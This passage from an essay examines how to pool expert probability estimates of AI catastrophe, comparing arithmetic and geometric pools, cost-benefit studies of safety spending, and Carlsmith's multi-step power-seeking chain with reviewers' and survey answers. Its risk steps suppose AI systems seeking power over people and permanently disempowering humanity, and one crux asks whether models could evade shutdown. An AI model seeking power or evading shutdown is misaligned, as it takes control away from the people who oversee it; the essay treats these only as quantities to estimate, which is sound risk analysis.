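That is true only if the more optimistic expert gets enough weight. If w is the chance that this expert is right, the original gamble is worth at least 50w, so it beats the certain 10 when w is above 20%. With a prize of 500,000, a w of 1 in 5,000 is enough. An analyst could reasonably set w lower than that if the prize were a lottery jackpot and the sceptical expert had read the rules. One commenter pointed out that well-calibrated people would almost never disagree this much, and that a sceptic willing to bet heavily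 at such odds would deserve a lot of weight. But without such knowledge, it is hard to be more than 99.98% sure that the optimistic expert is wrong.

Sevilla replied that the example falls under his exception for rival models. He still preferred the geometric pool for all-things-considered estimates, but said he was relying on intuition and that the exchange had made him less confident.

His original guidance suggested that the choice of average probably makes little difference to a cost-benefit analysis. That was reasonable for his example of four estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war, which ranged from 0.39% to 2.21%, because their pooled odds differ by a factor of only 1.3 depending on the average used. When two pooled estimates of AI risk differ tenfold, the expected losses calculated from them also differ tenfold.

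### Averaging outcomes instead of probabilities

Ord didn't think the arithmetic average of the probabilities was always right either. In another of his examples, one expert puts the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and the decision depends on how long the institution will last. At a constant yearly risk of p, the expected lifespan is 1/p years.

| Method | Yearly risk | Expected lifespan |
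|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool of the risks | 5.05% | 20 years |
| Geometric pool of the risks | 1.04% | 96 years |
| Average of the two lifespans | 0.198% (implied) | 505 years |

If one expert puts an institution's yearly risk of ending at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, the institution will last 10 years on average if the first is right and 1,000 years if the second is. When each expert is equally likely to be right, the correct expectation is 505 years. Averaging the risks arithmetically gives 5.05% a year, and an expected 20 years if that rate is applied every year forever. But the yearly risk should fall over time, because each year of survival makes the 10% estimate less likely to be right.

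More generally, an analyst should work out the value of a decision under each model and then average the values:

expected value = w₁V(p₁) + w₂V(p₂) + … + wₙV(pₙ),

where V(p) is what the decision is worth if the probability is p. When V is a straight line, as in Ord's gamble, this equals the value at the arithmetic pool. When V is proportional to 1/p, as with the lifespan, the equivalent probability is the harmonic mean, which is where the 0.198% comes from. The geometric pool would be the right one if the value of a decision were proportional to the log odds, but the expected number of deaths is proportional to the probability.

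The same two estimates can therefore need different averages for different questions. Ord imagined two surveyors who put the chance of a holiday rental collapsing each night at 50% and one in ten trillion. A guest who trusts them equally should sleep elsewhere, because the chance of a collapse tonight is 25%. Yet the expected number of nights before it collapses is about five trillion. (A commenter objected that neither surveyor could be describing a real building that people rent out.)

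Very sceptical estimates barely affect the average near-term risk but dominate humanity's expected lifespan. In Grilo's analysis of the XPT, the arithmetic pool of the yearly risks of AI extinction was 0.120%, which would give humanity about 830 years if the risk stayed constant and nothing else threatened us. But at least a twentieth of the nonzero forecasts were at or below 0.0000012% a year, which implies a lifespan of at least 83 million years. Averaging the lifespans instead would therefore give more than four million years, nearly all of it from forecasts that nobody can check. Anyone who values safety measures by the length of the future they protect must therefore worry about unreliable tiny probabilities even when using a mixture.

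### Rheingans-Yoo's two stages

Commenting on a model by a writer called Froolow that combined estimates of several steps towards an AI catastrophe, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, then at the FTX Foundation, suggested using both averages in turn. The analyst would first pool the experts' estimates geometrically, then decide how uncertain the result still is, take the arithmetic mean over that uncertainty and act on that mean.

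The first stage treats the experts' answers as evidence about the risk. The second stage uses the arithmetic mean because it is a mixture over the values the risk might still take.

In Rheingans-Yoo's illustration, three experts give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10. The geometric pool is about 1%, with a standard deviation that he described as a factor of 6.5 either way. The mean is higher. He put it at about 1.4%, which looks too low, since a bell curve in log odds with that standard deviation has a mean of about 3.9%. His proposed bet wins $98.80 or loses $1.20, so it breaks even at 1.2% and is worth taking at either mean but not at the geometric pool.

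His clearest example is a button that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and you think these equally likely. The button breaks even at a 20% chance of winning, since 20% of $80 and 80% of $20 are both $16.

| | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 25% | +$5 |
| Geometric pool | 9.0% | −$11 |

Rheingans-Yoo gave the geometric figure as about 9.85%, but 0.0985 is the pooled odds, which convert to a probability of 9.0%. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion. If a thousand people press buttons of this kind, half with a 1% chance of winning and half with a 49% chance, about 250 will win a total of $20,000 and about 750 will lose a total of $15,000. The average gain is $5 per person, which matches the expected value calculated from the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

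If 1% and 49% were instead two experts' answers, Rheingans-Yoo would start from their geometric pool of 9%, and pressing the button would make sense only if the remaining uncertainty raised the mean above 20%. Under his proposal, the analyst therefore has to decide how uncertain to be after hearing from the experts, rather than which average to use.

### What a safety measure is worth

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. The most that it is worth paying for is

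share of the risk removed × probability of catastrophe × value of what would be lost.

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. For the five estimates that gave an arithmetic pool of 22% and a geometric pool of 1.8%, the expected benefit is 2.2% of the stake using the arithmetic pool and 0.18% using the geometric pool. With eight billion lives at stake, that is 178 million lives saved or about 15 million. If the measure delayed AI development and also postponed medical advances, leading to 50 million deaths, it would be worth adopting under the arithmetic pool but not under the geometric pool.

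Rheingans-Yoo's method gives various answers between these, depending on the remaining uncertainty. The figures below assume a bell curve in log odds centred on the geometric pool:

| Remaining uncertainty | Mean risk | Most the measure is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.18% of the stake |
| What five independent errors would leave | about 7% | about 0.7% |
| As wide as the experts' disagreement | about 20% | about 2% |

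A larger group would bring the mean closer to the geometric pool if the experts have made independent errors, but would leave it close to the arithmetic pool if they hold rival models. The lasting disagreement in the XPT and the adversarial collaboration supports the wider range for AI risk. But an analyst has no reason to count people's difficulty with tiny numbers as uncertainty about AI.

### The probabilities in published studies

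The best-known cost-benefit studies of AI risk don't pool individual forecasts. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, uses Ord's personal estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, they combine to 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Ord's AI figure is for existential catastrophe, which could include permanent disempowerment, but Shulman and Thornley treat it as the risk of an event that kills at least five billion people.

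One proposed package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of catastrophe by an estimated 0.1 percentage points at least. This would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, discounted at 7% a year for a decade, the benefit is $646 billion.

Ord's estimates don't appear in that last calculation, because a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth the same whether the risk starts at 2% or 20%. They matter only for judging whether such a cut is achievable. Shulman and Thornley say that it often suffices for the risks to exceed some low value. If the AI risk were 1% a century instead of 10%, the total risk would fall by about half, since pandemics and nuclear war would remain. If the package still removed the same share of the total, the benefit would fall to about $320 billion, which is less than the cost. But that result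 depends on deliberately cautious assumptions. Under the ones Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefit is $8 trillion when the AI risk is 10%, and half of that is still ten times the cost.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. Even on the cautious assumptions, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. That is about 0.15% of the AI risk if the risk is 10% a century, or 1.5% of it if the risk is 1% a century. Someone who doubts that research grants can achieve either reduction has a reason to oppose the spending, but the choice of average is unlikely to decide whether it is worthwhile.

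The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies a similar method to the tournament's medians. The author warned that the workings were unchecked. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 implies about 1.5 million expected American deaths. Removing 1% of the risk would therefore save 15,000 lives, worth $105 billion at $7 million each. Discounting at 3% a year until 2100 reduces this to $10.5 billion. Other ways of summarizing the XPT forecasts would change the result in proportion:

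| Estimate of AI extinction by 2100 | Probability | Value to the US of removing 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.38% | $10.5 billion |
| Geometric pool of individual forecasts | about 0.43% | $12 billion |
| Geometric pool of the two group medians | 1.1% | $30 billion |
| Arithmetic pool of the two group medians | 1.7% | $47 billion |
| AI experts' median | 3% | $83 billion |
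| Arithmetic pool of individual forecasts | 3.5–9% | $97–250 billion |

The discounting matters as much as the choice of average. All the deaths are assumed to happen in 2100, which cuts their discounted value tenfold. If they happened in 2050 instead, every figure in the last column would be more than four times as high.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how large a safety budget should be. He treats AI as a one-time risk over the next decade or so and sets it at 1%, well below the survey medians of 5% and 10% that he cites. In his model, a country should keep spending until

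value of a little more consumption today = resulting fall in extinction risk × value of future life.

Spending has diminishing returns. In the baseline case, no budget can remove more than half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values a life at about 180 years of average consumption and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

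| Risk with no safety spending | Best yearly budget, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 1.8% | 22% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 22% | 47% |

The rows for 1.8% and 22% come from solving Jones's equation with his other baseline values. Between these rows, a twelvefold increase in risk only doubles the best budget, because a country that spends 22% of GDP has already removed most of the risk that spending can remove. At lower risks, the choice of average can determine whether a country should spend anything. The best budget falls to zero at a risk of about 0.24%, so a country whose arithmetic pool is 1% and whose geometric pool is 0.1% would spend 15.8% of GDP if it used the arithmetic pool and nothing if it used the geometric pool.

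Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the simulations. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and only 12.8% of the simulations gave zero. These averages show how sensitive the result is to the assumptions. They are not recommended budgets, because each simulation assumes that the government knows the true risk and how well spending works, whereas a real government has to choose one budget without knowing either. If it were uncertain only about the size of the risk, it should use the arithmetic mean, because the probability enters Jones's equation only as a multiplier. If all values between 0% and 2% are equally likely, that mean is 1% and the best budget is 15.8% of GDP.

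Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He also said that nobody needs to believe in a 90% risk to want action, since 1% is enough. His table supports action at a 1% risk but not at 0.1%.

### When everyone agrees

Economists have a separate argument for arithmetic pooling, based on the Pareto condition, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. The condition seems hard to reject, but it causes problems when people agree for contradictory reasons.

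Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with a duel. Two men want to fight because each is at least 85% sure of winning. Suppose each values a win at 1, a loss at −5 and no duel at 0. At 85%, a duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 to each of them, so both prefer it. But one will win and the other lose, so the total is 1 − 5 = −4 whatever their true chances. Their agreement is an example of spurious unanimity, which Gilboa and colleagues argue society need not endorse.

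Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) restrict the Pareto condition to choices that depend only on events to which everyone gives the same probability. They prove that society's values must then be a weighted sum of individuals' values, and that its probabilities must be a weighted arithmetic average of individuals' probabilities.

Geometric pooling can break the restricted condition. In the earlier example, two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 11%, but their geometric pool fell to 6.6% when the analyst listed extinction and disempowerment separately. Suppose a measure is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. Both people want it for the same reason, but a government that used the 6.6% would reject it.

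The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so a government could follow it and still give one expert nearly all the influence. Later economists have extended the result to societies that keep a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a version in which each probability in society's set must be a weighted average of probabilities that individuals hold.

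*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that even the restricted condition can force society to ignore what people know. In the earlier example, the industry expert and the safeguards expert each put the risk at 10%, but together they know enough to be certain of a catastrophe. If a measure is worthwhile only when the risk is above 20%, both oppose it, and the restricted condition requires society to oppose it too. Both would support the measure if they shared their evidence. The theorem is therefore a much better guide to combining opinions after people have shared their evidence than before.

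*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different test, which counts unanimous agreement only if everyone would still want the same thing under some single set of beliefs. The duel fails this test because no shared belief can give both men an 85% chance of winning. AI development could produce a similar case. Jones told Gilson that each company can reason that it should stay in the race because it may be safer than the others. They can't all be safer than the others, so if every company supported racing for that reason, their agreement would be poor evidence that racing is a good idea.

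### When the spread matters too

The arithmetic mean is enough to calculate the expected loss from a catastrophe, but it doesn't show how much a measure would reduce that loss. Rheingans-Yoo made this point with urns. Someone first picks an urn at random and then draws a ball from it, and a dangerous ball means catastrophe. The overall risk can be 10% in very different ways. The table compares a measure that halves the odds of drawing a dangerous ball from whichever urn comes up with one that halves the chance of getting the riskier urn:

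| Possible urns | Fall in risk from halving the odds within each urn | Fall in risk from halving the chance of the riskier urn |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 4.7 points | 0.05 points |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.1% (90% likely) or 99.1% (10% likely) | 0.13 points | 4.95 points |

For AI, the urns could be worlds in which aligning advanced systems is easy or nearly impossible. If we can't change which world we are in, and the risk is close to 0% or 100% in each, extra safety research may achieve little. But Rheingans-Yoo suggested that alignment might be hopeless only where anyone can build advanced AI, including groups with no safety team. In that case, limiting development to well-resourced organizations would change which world we end up in. The same expert estimates can fit either account, so analysts have to ask the experts why the risk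 might be high before they can tell which measures would help.

The spread also determines how much it is worth paying to find out which model is right. In the button example, someone who presses without further information gains $5 on average. If they could first learn whether their chance was 1% or 49%, they would press only at 49%, where the expected gain is $29, and would gain nothing otherwise. That averages $14.50, so the information is worth up to $9.50. If they already knew the chance was exactly 25%, further information about it would be worth nothing.

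Information about AI risk is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose two models give risks of 50% and 0.01% and are equally likely to be right, and a measure would cut the risk by a tenth. The measure is worth 5% of the value at stake under the first model and 0.001% under the second, so the arithmetic mean is about 2.5%.

| Cost of the measure, share of the stake | Decision without more information | Value of learning which model is right, share of the stake |
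|---|---|---|
| 1% | Adopt it | 0.5% |
| 3% | Reject it | 1% |
| 6% | Reject it | 0 |

At a cost of 1%, the government would save the money if the sceptical model turned out to be right. At 3%, it would adopt a measure that it would otherwise have rejected. At 6%, the measure isn't worth adopting under either model. (These values assume that the answer arrives in time, which may not be true if the danger comes first.)

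A geometric pool can hide the value of investigating further. One commenter imagined three equally trusted sources who put the chance of an organization shutting down within ten years at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The geometric pool is about 0.1%, while the arithmetic pool is 3.4%. At 0.1%, people might not investigate, even though one of the three sources sees a serious problem. Sevilla accepted that the spread matters when people can still gather information. Otherwise, he thought they should pool the estimates into one best guess and use it for every decision.

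The best crux question in the adversarial collaboration was whether evaluators would find that leading models could evade shutdown. The expected benefit of waiting for the answer looks small. The answer would barely change the median concerned participant's estimate, and few measures are worth adopting if the risk is 25% but not if it is 22.8%. A finding that they could would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, which could matter a great deal in Jones's model, but the sceptic thought this very unlikely.

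Some people think catastrophes call for more caution than an expected-value calculation provides. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites an argument by Kemp and colleagues that such calculations are insufficient for climate catastrophes. Ordinary risk aversion increases what people will pay to avoid a large loss, but it doesn't by itself make the spread of the estimates matter. If a catastrophe's probability is equally likely to be 50% or zero, its overall probability is 25%, the same as if it were known to be 25%.

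The spread does matter to someone who dislikes not knowing the odds. A government with that attitude might give the 50% model two thirds of the weight instead of half, and act as if the risk were 33%. It would do better to publish 25% as its estimate and explain the extra caution separately, so that people who share its beliefs but want less caution can still use the estimate.

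## Risk estimates built from several steps: whether to multiply or average first

Carlsmith reached his 5% estimate by dividing the path to catastrophe into six steps, estimating the probability of each one assuming that all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplying the results. When several people estimate the same steps, an analyst can multiply each person's probabilities and then average the products, or average the probabilities at each step and then multiply the averages. The two methods can give very different results, even with the same answers and the same averaging rule.

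The chain concerns AI systems with advanced capabilities that make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. All the steps have to happen by 2070:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that avoid unwanted power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look worth deploying | 40% |
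| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** |

The multiplication is exact if each probability assumes the earlier steps. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% a year later, according to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, but doesn't seem to have published new values for the steps.

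### Two experts and three steps

Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps. One expert gives each step a 90% chance and another gives each step 10%, so their overall estimates are 72.9% and 0.1%.

| Order | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each expert's answers, then pool | 36.5% | 4.9% |
| Pool each step, then multiply | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Pooling each step first gives 50% three times under either rule, because 90% and 10% are equally far from an even chance.

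The arithmetic results differ because the same expert gives the high answer at every step. For two steps with answers x and y,

average of x × y = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y.

Covariance is positive when people who give high answers at one step tend to give high answers at the other. For the first two steps of the example, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Adding the third step widens the gap, with 36.5% from multiplying first and 12.5% from averaging first.

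Averaging the answers at step 2 with equal weights is a mistake if the aim is to pool the two experts' forecasts arithmetically. The probability at step 2 assumes that step 1 has happened. If it has, the expert who gave it 90% made a better prediction than the one who gave it 10%, and Bayes' rule changes their weights from 50:50 to 90:10. The pooled probability of step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, not 50%. By step 3 the weights are 81:1 and the pooled probability is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5%, so arithmetic pooling gives the same result whether the analyst multiplies or averages first, as long as the analyst updates the weights at each step.

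The 12.5% would be correct if knowing which expert is right about one step didn't help us predict which is right about the next. That might be true if step 1 were about economics and step 2 about engineering, but it is unlikely if one expert is simply more worried about AI than the other.

With the geometric rule, the trouble comes from rescaling. The plain geometric mean of the probabilities is the same in either order. It is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for each step and 0.3³ = 0.027 for all three, and √(0.729 × 0.001) is also 0.027. But a geometric pool divides this number by the sum of the geometric means for every outcome on the analyst's list, and there are three plausible lists:

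| What the analyst pools | Divisor | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 | 12.5% |
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 0.547 | 4.9% |
| All four outcomes | 0.444 | 6.1% |

The four outcomes are stopping at step 1, 2 or 3, and reaching catastrophe. Pooling over all four gives step probabilities of 32%, 37.5% and 50%, which multiply to the total. But pooling the experts' answers about step 1 alone gives 50%, not 32%. An analyst who prefers the geometric rule therefore has to choose between step probabilities that multiply to the total and ones that pool the experts' answers about each step.

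### The reviewers' answers, step by step

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the reviewers' estimates. They answered the same six questions as Carlsmith, though not all of them accepted his structure:

| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
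| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
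| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | >77% |

(Soares merged the later steps into two, and gave each of them 95%.)

The pools of all twelve stated totals are 16.8% and 1.3%. Nine reviewers gave usable numbers for all six steps, which makes it possible to compare the two orders:

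| Rule, nine reviewers | Multiply, then pool | Pool each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Geometric pool | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Median | 3.5% | 9.6% |

The arithmetic and geometric pools differ more than eightfold if the analyst multiplies the steps first, but are close if they pool each step first. A reader who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the choice of pooling rule hardly matters.

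Taking the median at each step, instead of the median of the reviewers' totals, nearly triples the estimate. Several reviewers were each optimistic about a different step. Garfinkel gave step 3 only 15%, the software engineer gave step 4 only 10%, and Aschenbrenner gave step 5 only 20%. Each of these answers greatly lowers that reviewer's total, but taking the median at each step removes them, so the result describes an imaginary reviewer with none of these doubts.

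The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters Carlsmith's questions, and the median of their overall estimates also differed from the product of their median estimates for each step. Multiplying the medians gives about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but about a 0.5% chance of human disempowerment.

For the arithmetic pool, the correct weights at each step are proportional to the probability that each reviewer gave to reaching it:

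| Step | Plain average | Average with correct weights | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 64% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% | 70% |
| 3 | 52% | 62% | 39% |
| 4 | 58% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 53% | 74% | 49% |
| 6 | 84% | 94% | 90% |
| **All six** | **5.6%** | **11.2%** | **4.6%** |

The largest correction is at step 5, where a plain average gives Thorstad's 0.5% a ninth of the weight. Thorstad thought there was less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting that far, while Kokotajlo thought there was a 47% chance. If the world does reach step 5, Thorstad's view of AI will have proved much less accurate than Kokotajlo's, and the correct weight on Thorstad's estimate is about 1 in 32,000.

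### One doubt that affects several steps

Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of two answers, 0.1% at step 3 and 0.5% at step 5. Pooling just the other eight totals raises the geometric pool from 1.3% to 5.2%, but the arithmetic pool only from 11.2% to 12.6%.

In his review, Thorstad wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. He has since developed the first objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which argues that none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking. This is a reason for a low estimate at step 3, but it doesn't show how low, since a thesis can be true even if nobody has defended it well.

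Doubt about instrumental convergence also affects more than one step. Suppose a reviewer gives the thesis a 1% chance of being true, and gives steps 3 and 5 a 50% chance each if it is true and 0.1% each if it is false. Ignoring the other steps, steps 3 and 5 each have an overall chance of about 0.6%. But if step 3 happens, the thesis is probably true, so the chance of step 5 rises to about 42%. The chance of both is 0.25%. A reviewer who forgot to update and answered 0.6% for both steps would get a total about 70 times too low.

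Nothing shows that Thorstad made this mistake. He may have had separate reasons for thinking that even power-seeking systems would fail to disempower humanity. But anyone who gives an early step a tiny probability has to estimate the later steps while imagining that their early estimate was badly wrong, which is hard to do.

### Bates's recombined answers

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. It had put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 15% if anyone builds AGI, and it would have counted a figure below 3% as a major change. One entry, by Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, reached 1.6%. Bates, a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, adapted Carlsmith's chain and surveyed 42 people, mostly readers of that forum and similar sites. These are the geometric pools of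 their answers:

| Step, assuming AGI and the earlier steps | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately orders AGI to do something catastrophic | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
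| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Total risk, asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The product of 18.7% is close to the Future Fund's 15%. The 1.6% is the geometric pool of 5,000 totals. Bates calculated each total by drawing a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplying the six answers. The arithmetic pool of the same totals was about 9.7%. Slightly more than half of the totals were below 3%, and about 5% were at or above 50%.

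Bates explained the low figure by saying that high and low answers don't cancel in a chain. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give a total of 1.3%, and a further step can't raise it, even with an answer of 100%. This is true and explains why so many of the totals are small, but it doesn't lower their average. When the computer draws the answer for each step independently, the average total equals the product of the average answers, apart from chance variation.

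The three-step example shows the same thing. Combining the two experts' answers in every possible way gives eight totals: 72.9% once, 8.1% three times, 0.9% three times and 0.1% once. Half of them are below 1%, yet their arithmetic pool is 12.5%, compared with a geometric pool of 3.2%.

In the comments on the essay, Bates supplied enough further results to compare all three procedures on the survey:

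| Procedure | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each respondent's answers, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Recombine the answers, multiply, then pool | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Pool each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |

(Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows don't use exactly the same data.)

The 18.7% and the 1.6% both come from the geometric rule. Most of the fall from one to the other comes from pooling after the multiplication instead of before it, although the essay presents the fall as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously. Under the arithmetic rule, recombining the answers gives almost the same result as pooling each step.

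Most of the fall also depends on the lowest answers. A reader suggested removing the most extreme tenth of the answers at each step, as careful forecasting groups sometimes do. Bates reran the analysis without the lowest tenth, and the geometric pool rose to about 7%. Answers still differed by an order of magnitude on only one step, whether AGI could disempower humanity.

### Are the steps independent?

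One commenter imagined Aida, who gives each of six steps a 10% probability, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, which average to 47%. Recombining their answers creates dozens of imaginary experts who agree with Aida about some steps and with Bjorn about others, and the average across every combination is only 2.6%. The commenter thought that Aida and Bjorn must disagree so consistently because they have different models of the world. If Bjorn is wrong about the first step, we should trust him less about the rest.

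Bates called this the strongest argument against the method, but found only modest correlations between respondents' answers, mostly involving the question about alignment. Another reader proposed a more direct test, comparing recombined totals with the respondents' own, which should be similar if the answers are independent. The arithmetic pool is 17.3% for the respondents' own totals but 9.7% for the recombined ones. Bates accepted that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, but replied that an error of that size was tolerable when the uncertainty covered orders of magnitude.

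That is a fair defence of the claim that respondents disagree enormously, but a weaker defence of recombining, because the respondents' own totals were available and didn't require any assumption about independence. One critic who generally favours geometric pooling said Bates should have pooled those totals, which would have given 2.3%.

Correlations in the world are a separate problem. For instance, if people first reach AGI by copying human brains, alignment might be easier because the system would start with human values. Bates mentions this case and admits that random recombination can't deal with it. A single respondent can account for it by considering how AGI will arrive when answering the question about alignment, but recombining the answers then pairs that person's view of alignment with somebody else's view of the earlier steps.

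### The 7.6% of totals above 35%

Critics also objected to pooling the 5,000 totals geometrically. Bates describes them as worlds that we might live in, and concludes that we probably live in one with a risk below 3%. But 7.6% of the totals are above 35%. If there is a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 35%, the overall risk is at least

0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7%,

even if every other world is perfectly safe. Allowing for the 5% of totals at or above 50%, and the 13% that lie between 3% and 7%, raises the minimum to about 3.8%. The 1.6% therefore can't be the probability of catastrophe if the distribution means what Bates took it to mean. The law of total probability gives 9.7%, and Rheingans-Yoo's argument about bets leads to the same number.

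The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if there should be so many of them. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe contained 10 billion other civilizations or none. The expected number is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone, so it wouldn't be surprising to see no aliens. In that problem, the average number of civilizations is a poor guide to the probability of there being none.

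One critic pointed out that AI risk doesn't have this gap between a number and a probability, because the average of several possible risks is itself a probability. The 50% chance that we are alone is also an arithmetic average, of 0% and 100%.

Bates replied that the essay was mainly about the distribution, not the choice of average, and that Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric pool as a summary of it. If a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the average risk is about 3%, but the risk is below 1% in three of the four combinations. Bates thought organizations funding work on AI risk should prepare separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and spend much more on finding out which one we live in.

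To illustrate this, Bates imagined a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells the owner that houses in the area wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance of fire each year, while the rest have a 1% chance. The owner needs to find out who wired the house, and then either replace the wiring or stop worrying, instead of planning for a 10% risk.

The argument works for the house because Smith either did the wiring or didn't. The survey didn't ask about anything comparable. One commenter described two people who both answer 50%. The first thinks the outcome is pure chance. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk. Only the second believes in high-risk and low-risk worlds, but the survey records the same answer for both. Bates's distribution therefore shows how much people disagree and how their answers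 combine if an analyst shuffles them, but it doesn't show that the actual risk is probably below 3%.

### Do chains produce estimates that are too low?

Dividing the risk into steps can make respondents' answers too low, and combining those answers correctly wouldn't fix that. Soares and other critics of Carlsmith's report call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. When estimating a step, people may fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or may avoid answers close to 100% because such answers seem overconfident. Even if the outcome is nearly certain, six answers of 90% multiply to only 53%.

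Two of the reviewers provide some evidence for this. Garfinkel was surprised that his estimates for the steps implied a risk of only 0.4%, and wrote in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's estimates multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, partly because he was worried about this fallacy.

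Bates thought the survey's respondents were consistent, because the product of the pooled steps (18.7%) was close to the pool of their direct estimates (23.2%). But pooling each step first hides inconsistencies within each person's answers. When Bates multiplied each person's answers first, the geometric pool was 2.3%, a tenth of the pooled direct estimates. A few people with several very low answers could account for much of this gap, and the missing answers may matter too. Still, nearly all the respondents put the risk above the 1.6% that Bates derived from their answers.

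A low product might also be the more accurate figure. People tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story, and writing out the steps can make them notice how many things have to happen. If someone's product differs from their direct answer, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which.

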